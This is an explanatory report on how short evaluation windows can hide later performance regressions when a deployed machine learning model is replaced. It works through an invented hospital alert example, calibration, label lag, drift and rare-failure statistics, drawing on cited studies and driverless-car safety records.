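# Short evaluation windows and hidden regressions in deployed machine learning systems

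## Evaluation windows and hidden regressions

Organisations that run machine learning systems replace them from time to time, by retraining a model on newer data, installing a vendor's update, or switching to a different model. They usually compare the new version with the old one for some days or weeks and, if it does at least as well, keep it, often for years. Even when a team makes this comparison honestly and competently, the new version sometimes does worse over the years that follow.

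CRISP-DM, the process model that many industrial data projects follow, has no phase for monitoring and maintenance. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) added one because a machine learning model makes decisions over a long period, and its performance degrades if nobody adapts it to a changing environment.

### A hospital alert

The example used throughout is invented. A hospital runs software that estimates each admitted patient's probability of deterioration within seven days, meaning death or an unplanned move to intensive care. When the estimate reaches 20%, the software alerts a nurse, who goes to see the patient. The version in use is the *incumbent*. The vendor offers a retrained version, the *candidate*, and the hospital tests it for 28 days, the *evaluation window*.

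During the 28-day window, 2,000 patients come in and 100 deteriorate. Both versions score every patient throughout, but the nurses see only the incumbent's alerts for the first 14 days and only the candidate's for the last 14. On day 28 the candidate looks slightly better, so the hospital keeps it and switches the incumbent off. Nobody plans to review the choice for three years. This period is the *decision horizon*, and the window covers about 2.6% of it.

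The first fortnight resembles a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes as testing a model in its intended clinical setting without affecting care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a length-of-stay model silently for six months and 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, but even six months is only a sixth of a three-year horizon. Silent trials have no standard length. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Adelaide University's statement on the Tikhomirov review, reports huge variation in how hospitals run them and a lack of clear guidelines. Less is known about what happens after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another scoping review, found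 little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

### What counts as a regression

A *regression* is performance worse than the incumbent's would have been under the same conditions. Let D(t) be the candidate's performance minus the incumbent's at time t, with the same patients, wards and staff. The window gives an estimate of the average of D over 28 days, but the hospital needs the average over three years. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, uses a target of this kind for medical software, the expected loss of whichever version is in use at each step, averaged over the whole period of use.

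A candidate model's average effect during the evaluation window can have the opposite sign from its average effect over the whole deployment. Suppose the candidate catches four more deteriorating patients a month than the incumbent would have for the first six months, then two fewer a month for the next thirty. A report on day 28 would correctly show a gain of four. Over the full three years, the candidate would gain 24 catches and lose 60, a net loss of 36.

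After day 28 the hospital can no longer observe D, because it has switched the incumbent off. It could have kept a *holdback*, a randomly chosen group of patients who stay on the old version. Without one, it can track how the candidate's performance changes but can't compare it with the incumbent's. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, count a model as degraded when its score on current data falls more than a set margin below its score on the original validation data. If a new kind of patient arrives and both versions lose three points of accuracy, both have degraded in this sense. But the candidate is no worse relative to the incumbent than it was before, and switching back would gain nothing.

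Models do not always decay at the same rate, though. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tracked suicide-risk models trained with several methods as the gap between training year and test year widened. AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, fell for all of them. At a gap of eight years, it had fallen by an average of 12.1% for one method and by more than 17% for two others. The method with the smallest decline also had the lowest initial AUC, so the smaller decline was no reason to choose it.

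New versions also disappoint because of failures that longer observation does not fix. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that an overfitted model has absorbed noise from its training data, so it ranks new patients less well and gives them risks that are too extreme. Every patient in the window is new, so overfitting is visible from the first day. With too few patients, chance can hide a real difference. Testing at twenty hospitals for the same 28 days would fix that, but it would not reveal a problem with the candidate that starts in month seven.

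A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed 28 deployments of AI systems and distinguished this fault, which they call "proxy displacement", from "temporal collapse", in which evaluators mistake short-term performance for lasting capability. In one case of proxy displacement, an algorithm targeted insurers' costs when the aim was to find patients in need. Tracking costs for three years would not have corrected that error.

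Some researchers use "regression" for single cases. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) study "negative flips", answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They tested five updates to openly downloadable language models on a set of programming problems. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. An update can cause negative flips and still raise average performance. In this report, "regression" always means a drop in average performance, although a hospital has good reason to ask which patients the flips affect.

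### Ranking and calibration

Studies of whether a model has become worse often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC or the c-statistic), which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Each patient who deteriorated is paired with each patient who did not, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who deteriorated, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The result can also depend on whether the unit of evaluation is the patient or the prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of version 2 of a real hospital alert on 31,951 hospitalizations, compares using each patient's highest prediction before sepsis with using every prediction.

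AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: among patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should deteriorate. Two numbers summarise it. Both come from converting each predicted probability p to its log-odds, L = log(p/(1−p)), and fitting the actual outcomes to L:

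- log-odds of the outcome = a + L. Here a is the *calibration intercept*. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the risks are too high on average.
- log-odds of the outcome = a′ + bL. Here b is the *calibration slope*. Its target is 1, and a value below 1 means that the risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

Suppose the hospital's 2,000 patients fall into three groups. The incumbent happens to be perfectly calibrated, and two possible candidates are not.

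| | Patients | Deteriorated | Incumbent | "Doubled" candidate | "Stretched" candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Medium risk | 400 | 40 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| High risk | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | | | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Calibration intercept | | | 0 | −0.90 | 0.04 |
| Calibration slope | | | 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

All three versions put the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The doubled candidate predicts 200 deteriorations when 100 occur. At the 20% threshold, the incumbent sends nurses to 100 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate, and the doubled candidate sends them to 500, of whom 70 deteriorate. The doubled candidate catches more cases, but the hospital could get the same result by lowering the incumbent's threshold to 10%. The stretched candidate predicts 97.5 deteriorations in total, which is close to the actual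 100, so its error shows up only in the slope.

Van Calster and McLernon's paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771. But it overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

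The same gap can develop over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of the period, in 2001, EuroSCORE predicted 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

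A routine retraining choice can cause a hidden regression immediately. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) built ovarian cancer models with and without a common step that artificially balances the numbers of sick and healthy patients in the training data. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without this step, but the step moved the calibration intercept from about 0 to between −1.3 and −1.5. A hospital that checked only AUROC would approve such a model whether it evaluated it for 28 days or 1,000.

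### Three ways a regression stays hidden

A regression will not appear during the evaluation window if its cause has not happened yet. Suppose the candidate model relies heavily on one blood test and the incumbent does not. In month seven, after the window has closed, the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads slightly higher. The higher readings could affect the candidate's predictions more than the incumbent's.

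Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a late change of this sort in a live suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the model's first year, staff screened a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. A 28-day evaluation at any point in the first year would not have shown this change. The rise is not evidence of a regression, however, because the figure stayed at 22 in the original population and a different model might have done just as badly on the new patients. This is why the definition of a regression requires a comparison under the same conditions.

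**The regression is present, but the outcomes or the measures are late.** *Label lag* is the delay between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. In the example it is seven days, so on day 28 the patients scored in the final week still have no complete outcome. If the hospital also cares about deaths within 90 days, it won't have complete outcomes for those until day 118. Until then it has to rely on a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that it hopes will predict the long-term effect. Feng's approval scheme assumes correct labels for every monitored case at every step, though the paper acknowledges that these are not always easy to get. A measure can also be late because the hospital schedules it late. The stretched candidate passes if the hospital computes AUROC now and leaves calibration to an annual review.

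A short evaluation may not detect a regression if people initially compensate for it. Nurses who do not yet trust a new alert may check unflagged patients by hand and find the ones it missed. Once they stop these checks, the alert's misses can affect patient care.

The incumbent can also hide the candidate's misses, because nurses act on the incumbent's alerts in the first fortnight. Suppose only the incumbent flags a certain patient, a nurse responds, and treatment prevents the deterioration. The data will count the incumbent's alert as a false alarm and the candidate's silence as correct. Van Calster and Steyerberg's paper describes the general problem that effective treatment prevents some of the predicted events, and nobody observes what would have happened without it. In the second fortnight the bias works against the candidate. A hospital that ran only a silent test would see only the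 bias in the candidate's favour, and its patients would lose the protection of the incumbent's alerts on the day the incumbent was switched off.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a short window comes down to four claims.

1. The decision outlasts the window.
2. Conditions will change after the window.
3. The change hurts the candidate more than the incumbent.
4. The window gives no usable advance sign of this.

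If all four claims hold and the later losses outweigh the early gains, a candidate can pass a sound test and still be a regression over the decision horizon. When a regression is hidden because outcomes arrive late, the first and fourth claims are enough, since the candidate is already worse. When compensation hides the regression, the change is that the compensation ends.

If the hospital decides afresh every 28 days, no decision outlasts the evaluation window, and a bad choice lasts only about a month. But frequent decisions can let small losses accumulate, which statisticians call bio-creep. If the hospital accepts any version that catches at most one percentage point fewer deteriorations than the version before it, the share caught could fall by thirteen points after thirteen approvals in a year, even if every version passed its test. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications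 to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies with no guaranteed error rate. Two policies designed to control errors limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

If conditions stay the same, any 28 days are as good a sample of the future as any other 28, and only the number of patients matters. Change can come from *drift* (in the data or in how they relate to outcomes), from a *maintenance change* to something around the model, such as a sensor or a data pipeline, or from an *operator change* in how staff behave. Van Calster and Steyerberg argue that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually an implicit one. That date may be far off. Davis and colleagues also followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt whose ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no significant trend for two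 and a half years. Feng's scheme has an adjustable parameter for how far the approver believes that past performance predicts future performance.

The third claim looks like the weakest as a general rule. A candidate has often been trained on more recent data than the incumbent, and Guan and colleagues cite work in which models built on older hospital records did worse than models built on newer ones. If change hurts the incumbent more, a short test underrates the candidate. If it hurts both equally, the hospital has a maintenance problem but made the right choice. The claim holds only if something particular to the candidate, such as its reliance on that one blood test, makes it more vulnerable to change than the incumbent.

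If the window does contain signs of the regression, the team could find it without waiting longer. A breakdown of the candidate's inputs would show its reliance on the blood test. *Telemetry*, meaning operating signals, such as missing inputs and data delays, that can be measured without outcomes, might show that results from that test already arrive late. The laboratory probably knows when it will replace the analyser, and calling to ask would be much faster than extending the window to seven months.

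## What a clean short test can show

Suppose the hospital asks the laboratory and its other suppliers about planned changes, hears of none, and finishes the 28 days without a sign of trouble. That result is good evidence against large faults present from the start. The "doubled" candidate in the table above, for example, would have sent nurses to about 18 patients a day instead of about four, and the wards would have complained within a week. The result is much weaker evidence against faults that are rare or grow slowly.

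### Rare failures

A rare but serious failure, here called a severe miss, occurs when the software raises an alert that never reaches a nurse. Thirty hospitals like the one in the example run the 28-day test together and record 3,000 alerts and no severe misses.

If every alert has the same probability p of going missing, the probability of 3,000 deliveries in a row is (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the hospitals would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. The general version is the *rule of three*: after n cases without an event, the upper 95% limit on the event's probability is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends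 the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death or complication.

Suppose the vendor supplies this version to 115 such hospitals, which together get about 150,000 alerts a year. A rate of 0.1% would mean 150 severe misses a year. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 alerts without a severe miss, or two years of use at all 115 hospitals. At a single hospital, nurses see the candidate's alerts only in the second fortnight, when there are about 50 of them, so the limit is about 6%.

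The rule also assumes that alerts go missing independently of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why a program's failures may cluster. Inputs that cause failures can arrive in runs, and one failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. If a crashed server loses every alert at one hospital for a day, the test should be counted in hospital-days. Thirty hospitals over 28 days make 840 hospital-days, so the limit is 3/840, or 0.36%, which is about 535 lost alerts a year instead of 150. If the crash happens at the vendor and affects all the hospitals, there are only 28 days to count, and the limit is around 10%.

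Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A possible explanation is that a system whose failures cluster strongly would also have long runs of success between clusters, while a few isolated failures are some evidence that its failures don't cluster.

### Slow divergence

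A common error can also become slightly more common every month. Suppose the incumbent makes an error on a steady 5% of patients, while the candidate starts at 5% and gets worse by 0.2 percentage points a month. Over the first month the gap averages 0.1 points, or about two extra errors among the 2,000 patients in the window. Chance alone typically moves the total by about ten in either direction.

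A standard formula gives the number of patients each version needs, if different patients go to each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists, to 80%. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

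| Time since the switch | Gap | Patients needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| First month (average) | 0.1 points | 750,000 |
| 3 months | 0.6 points | 22,000 |
| 6 months | 1.2 points | 5,800 |
| 12 months | 2.4 points | 1,600 |

If the hospital split its admissions between the two versions, it would need 57 years to detect a gap as small as the first month's. After a year, the gap would be large enough to detect in about six weeks, but only if the hospital still had the incumbent running. Extra errors would already be accumulating by then. Over the full three years, the gap would average 3.6 points, or about 2,800 extra errors among 78,000 patients.

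The hospital needs fewer patients than the table suggests, because both versions score every patient. Patients on whom both are right or both are wrong do not help to separate the versions, so the noise comes only from patients on whom just one is right. If that is 1% of patients, the number needed to detect a gap of 0.1 points falls to (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 / 0.001², or about 78,000. That is a tenth of the number in the table, but it is still every patient the hospital will admit in the three years the decision stands.

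### More patients or more time

A large vendor might be able to find 750,000 patients per version in a single month. It would then learn that the candidate makes errors on 5.1% of patients instead of 5.0%, and it would probably conclude that the difference is too small to matter. The gap matters because it is growing. Detecting the growth within the month would take about three times as many patients, and the vendor still wouldn't know whether the growth would continue.

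Patients admitted in the same month share a season, staff and software versions. Adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of how the candidate performs under those conditions. The sample size for estimating how it performs when conditions change is the number of changes during the test, which is usually tiny.

Suppose a change that affects the candidate model, such as a new laboratory analyser or a new way of recording a diagnosis, happens once every 90 days on average. The hospital can expect about twelve such changes over three years. If they occur independently and at a constant average rate, the probability that a 28-day window contains none is exp(−28/90), or about 73%. This probability is the same whether the hospital scores 2,000 patients in those 28 days or two million.

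Testing at more hospitals can help, depending on the kind of change. If each hospital replaces its analysers on its own schedule, a 28-day test at twenty hospitals would include about six changes, with only a 0.2% chance of including none. But a national coding reform or the start of winter affects all twenty at once, so the chance of including no such change is 73%, the same as for one hospital.

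Real changes are often not independent, because an organisation may install several at once after a new budget or a merger. If they come in threes, every 270 days on average, the long-run rate is the same but the chance that the window contains none rises to 90%. If a change comes exactly every 90 days, a window that starts on a random day misses it with probability 62/90, or 69%, which is only slightly better than the 73% for independent changes. But the hospital can look up the schedule and place the window across the date. If it forbids other software changes during the test to keep the comparison clean, the test is certain to miss them all.

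Surviving one change also proves little. After a single trial without harm, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of changes that would harm the candidate, so it could still be vulnerable to most of the others.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence a hypothetical driverless car's failure-free winter driving provides about its safety in summer, with the software unchanged. The assessor in the example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The paper computes the lowest confidence in summer safety that is consistent with this belief and a few others. In the example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide only about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones.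 Adding those 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the assessor's confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little.

The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 does not apply generally, because it depends on invented inputs and deliberate pessimism. But the example is also a favourable case, because the new season is probably easier than the old one. A team that tested in summer and plans to operate in winter could not start from that assumption.

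### Outcomes that arrive late

Label lag makes the last part of any window less informative than it looks. In the hospital, the lag is uneven because bad outcomes become known sooner than good ones. If a patient deteriorates on day two, the hospital knows that day, but it must wait the full seven days to record that a patient did not deteriorate.

Suppose exactly 5% of patients deteriorate under either version, so there is no difference to find. The incumbent's fortnight has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate, and the hospital knows all their outcomes by day 28. The candidate's fortnight also has 1,000 patients, 500 in each week. Outcomes for the first week are complete, with 25 deteriorations. In the second week's group, 25 patients will also deteriorate, but only about 12 have done so by day 28, and the hospital can't yet classify the other 488 patients from that week.

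If the analyst counts only patients with a known outcome, the candidate's fortnight has 37 deteriorations among 512 patients, or 7.2%, and the candidate looks harmful. Assuming that every patient without a recorded deterioration stayed well gives 37 among 1,000, or 3.7%, and the candidate appears to prevent a quarter of deteriorations. Both differences come entirely from how the analyst counts patients whose outcomes aren't yet known. The simplest correct method is to leave out every patient scored in the last seven days, deteriorated or not, which leaves one week of the candidate's fortnight to analyze.

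Patients who deteriorate quickly may also differ from those who deteriorate slowly. A candidate model that recognises patients who are about to collapse but misses those who decline over six days will look better on day 28 than a week later.

In *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation*, Shankar, Herman and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a rider would tip more than 10% of the fare, then scored it on the following months as if it were deployed. When they kept only 10% of the outcomes and delayed each by a random amount, the measured accuracy curve no longer matched the true one. Their delays were unrelated to the tips, but in the hospital the delay depends on the outcome, so it also skews measured accuracy in a particular direction.

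### Cumulative and sliding windows

Even with complete outcomes, averaging over a long period can hide a recent drop in accuracy. A *cumulative window* includes every case since the start, while a *sliding window* includes only the most recent ones, such as those from the last seven days. If a candidate model is right on 95% of patients for three weeks and on 88% in the fourth, with equal numbers each week, the cumulative figure on day 28 is about 93.3%, while the seven-day figure is 88%. The drop is harder to see in the cumulative figure after a longer good period. After 26 weeks at 95%, a week at 88% lowers that figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

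The taxi model had this kind of drop in March 2020, when the pandemic reached New York. Shankar and colleagues found that its accuracy fell clearly when measured over a seven-day window but barely moved when measured cumulatively. The share of riders who tipped fell at the same time, and accuracy followed it closely. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the model had become worse, because a model can lose accuracy when one kind of case becomes rarer, even if it handles each kind as well as before. The drop would be a regression only if an older model had done better on the same rides.

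Sliding windows, however, give noisy estimates. In one week the hospital sees about 25 deteriorations. If a version catches 30% of them on average, chance alone will move the weekly figure between roughly 12% and 48%. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, measured a similar trade-off in software that monitors aerial images for changes. They ran several statistical tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images from a source the model had not been trained on. Larger windows generally improved detection but take longer to fill. One test detected the change reliably even with 16 images, while another rarely did so with small windows.

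Shankar and colleagues recommend tracking several window lengths at once, along with the share of cases in each class. That seems sensible for the hospital too, but a team that checks several figures every week will see some alarming ones by chance, so it needs an alarm rule that allows for this.

### Driverless cars and successive releases

Driverless cars combine rare events with frequent version changes. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making such cars verifiably safe, estimates that they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. The human rate is about one death per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives a similar distance, 300 million miles, for a record with no deaths. At the time, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

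By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which it reports is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The record is ample for more common events such as injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 of these per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The record covers only conditions in the cities Waymo serves, which get no appreciable snow, so neither Waymo's figures nor the human ones include driving in snow.

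These miles were also driven by many versions of the software. *Certified Control* argues that a record of few accidents stops being valid evidence as soon as the code changes. This seems too strong for a small correction to an otherwise unchanged system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a model of how reliability has grown over past versions may give some confidence in the next one. But reliability does not have to improve with every version, so each still needs some road testing. For machine learning components, the same work says that relying on data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because the models are so hard to explain.

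Waymo pools data from its releases to preserve statistical power, since dividing the miles into smaller portions would make every comparison less certain. How much this matters depends on the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty releases had each driven about nine million miles. At Waymo's average rate, each release would have about six injury crashes, compared with 34 for human drivers over the same distance. Nine million miles would be more than enough to show that a single release is safer than human drivers.

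It is much harder to determine whether a release is safer than the previous one, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between a candidate and an incumbent. The formula used above for slow divergence also works for crash counts, with crashes per million miles in place of the error terms. To detect a doubling of the injury crash rate with 80% power, Waymo would need to drive about 35 million miles with each release. To detect a 25% increase, it would need about 420 million miles with each, far more than it has driven in its history.

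The pooled figure would not reveal such a release either, because it is cumulative. If one of the thirty had twice the injury-crash rate of the others, the overall reduction would move from about 82.1% to 81.5%, which still rounds to 82%. Given the distances needed, Waymo could hardly wait for crash counts before judging a new release. It treats a release's safety as a separate question from the company's overall record, and tests each candidate beforehand with a range of methods against set acceptance criteria. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

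## Drift in the world and in recorded data

Drift is one way conditions can change after a test. The world itself may change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients, or only the records may change, as when staff begin to enter diagnoses under a new set of codes. Either change can make a model less accurate, because all its inputs come from the records.

### Inputs, outcome rates and the relation between them

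Let X be the information a model receives about a patient, and let Y be whether the patient deteriorates. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the risk that goes with any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. The hospital opens a stroke ward and admits more elderly patients, but an 80-year-old with a given set of blood results is in as much danger as before.
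- *Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y). Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained models to predict the party of American politicians from their tweets. In 2015 Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X) itself. A new drug halves the danger that goes with a certain blood result, so the same input now calls for a lower prediction.

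The kind of drift affects which measure shows the damage. Suppose a virus raises the hospital's deterioration rate from 5% to 10%, but the distribution of inputs stays the same among patients who deteriorate and among those who stay well. AUROC compares the scores of these two groups, and neither group's scores have changed, so AUROC stays the same. But the overall odds of deterioration have risen from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of 2.1, and by Bayes' theorem each patient's odds have risen by the same factor. A patient to whom the model still assigns a 10% risk now has a 19% risk.

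Covariate shift can do harm because models are usually less accurate on kinds of patients that were rare in their training data, and those errors matter more once such patients become common. It would do no harm to a model that was right about every kind of patient.

The three kinds often occur together. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, the study of suicide-risk models, uses diagnosis codes both as inputs and to identify suicide attempts, so a change of coding system can alter the inputs and the definition of the outcome at once.

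### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

American hospitals introduced sudden drift into their records in 2015, when they replaced the ICD-9 codes with ICD-10. In the suicide-risk study, a standard model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888 on patients from 2020. The same kind of model trained on records up to 2015 had an AUC of 0.824. The second model's records also ended four years earlier, so the new codes probably explain only part of the gap.

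*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a steep case of gradual drift in a classifier trained once to predict engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUC fell steadily over 52 weeks, from about 0.76 to below 0.45. That is worse than random ranking, so some of the signals the classifier had learned had probably reversed their relationship with engagement by the end. If the AUC fell at a constant rate, it dropped by only about 0.02 in the first four weeks.

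Recurring drift often follows the seasons. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found a yearly cycle in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times, although the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather records had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year. A candidate model trained on a short recent period could therefore do well in a June test and badly in January.

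### The same drift can spare one model and ruin another

Vela and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models age across several industries. They used 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. On each dataset they tried four standard kinds of model: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks.

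To imitate a deployment, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a later date. The time between the two dates is the model's age, a. They ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments for each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, and computed an error ratio for each one:

E(a) = MSE(t₀ + a) / MSE(t₀)

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its MSE has doubled.

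Performance degraded with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that fitted badly from the start, so neither explains this figure. The 91% includes moderate as well as explosive increases in error, so it is not the share of models that became useless. In some pairs the typical error stayed reasonably low while the gap between good and bad deployments widened.

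One neural network stayed accurate for a year and then began to fail. No particular change in the data explained the timing, and ridge regression stayed accurate with the same training and test data. Other models kept nearly the same error for several years even though their data were plainly drifting. Data drift by itself is therefore a poor predictor of failure.

Vela and colleagues go further and call ageing a separate phenomenon from drift, which seems too strong. If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes never changed, a fixed model's expected error would be the same on any day, so ageing requires some drift. Whether that drift does damage depends on the model. For example, random forests and boosted trees generally can't predict a value outside the range of their training outcomes. If a share price keeps rising, their predictions will eventually be too low, while a linear model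 may be able to follow it.

### Measuring loss with age

The error ratio compares a model's performance with its own earlier performance, which can mislead if the task has become harder for every model. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify tweets from 2015. It scored 91.4 on tweets from the same year on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. On tweets from 2020 it scored 48.4, a fall of 43 points. But a model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on the 2020 tweets, so about 13 of the 43 points reflect harder tweets and the other 30 reflect the old model's age.

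*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* turns this second comparison into a formula. Let AUC(s, t) be the score of a model trained on data from year s and tested on patients from year t. The loss at age Δ is

A(Δ) = average over test years t of [AUC(t, t) − AUC(t − Δ, t)] / [AUC(t, t) − 0.5]

The old model's relative loss is the gap between its score and that of a new model trained in the test year, divided by the new model's lead over random ranking, which scores 0.50. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 divided by 0.30, or 10%.

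On this scale, a model trained on all the pooled records lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight, the figure quoted earlier. If a new model scored 0.80, the eight-year-old one would score about 0.76. The paper's own method trains a model to withstand a range of plausible future changes. That model lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured how never updating a model affects its performance, using a much larger dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then tested the model on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. For comparison, they retrained the same kind of model every year on the previous three years of loans, with identical settings.

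The model that was never updated had a mean AUC of 0.608 over the nine years, compared with 0.661 for the retrained model, so its average lead over random ranking was about a third smaller. Its predicted default rates were off by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the retrained model. Adjusting the old model's probabilities every year without retraining it reduced its average error in the predicted rates to 2.6 points but left the AUC at 0.608. Simple label shift, as described above, would have left the ranking intact, so something else must also have gone wrong.

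The old model's age may not explain the whole gap. It was trained on loans made between June 2007 and the end of 2009, a period that includes the financial crisis, and it may have had less training data than the retrained versions. The study covers only one dataset and assumes that every default is known by the end of the year, with no label lag.

### When two versions change places

Ageing matters to the choice between a candidate and an incumbent only if they age at different rates. Suppose the hospital's candidate starts with an error rate of 10% of patients, which rises by 0.5 percentage points a month, while the incumbent's starts at 11% and rises by 0.2 points a month. The candidate's one-point lead shrinks by 0.3 points a month, so the incumbent makes fewer errors after about 3.3 months (1/0.3).

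| Months after the test begins | Candidate's error | Incumbent's error | Candidate's total errors compared with the incumbent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 11.2% | 18 fewer |
| 3.3 | 11.7% | 11.7% | 36 fewer |
| 6.7 | 13.3% | 12.3% | equal |
| 12 | 16.0% | 13.4% | 208 more |
| 36 | 28.0% | 18.2% | 3,432 more |

The last column assumes 78,000 patients over the three years, as before. A 28-day test would correctly show the candidate ahead, but the narrowing of its lead would be far too small to detect.

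In general, a candidate that starts g points ahead and loses d points of its lead per month falls behind after g/d months. After 2g/d months, its later errors have cancelled out its early gains. Over a decision horizon of H months, it therefore makes more errors in total only if d is greater than 2g/H. With a one-point lead and a three-year horizon, this threshold is only 0.056 points a month. But if the hospital reviewed its choice every six months, even the fast-ageing candidate in the table would be slightly better for the first six months.

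Errors on 28% of patients would probably attract attention long before the three years ended, but a slower decline might not. If the candidate's error rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points a month, the two versions would have equal error rates after ten months, and the candidate would still make about 620 more errors than the other version over the three years.

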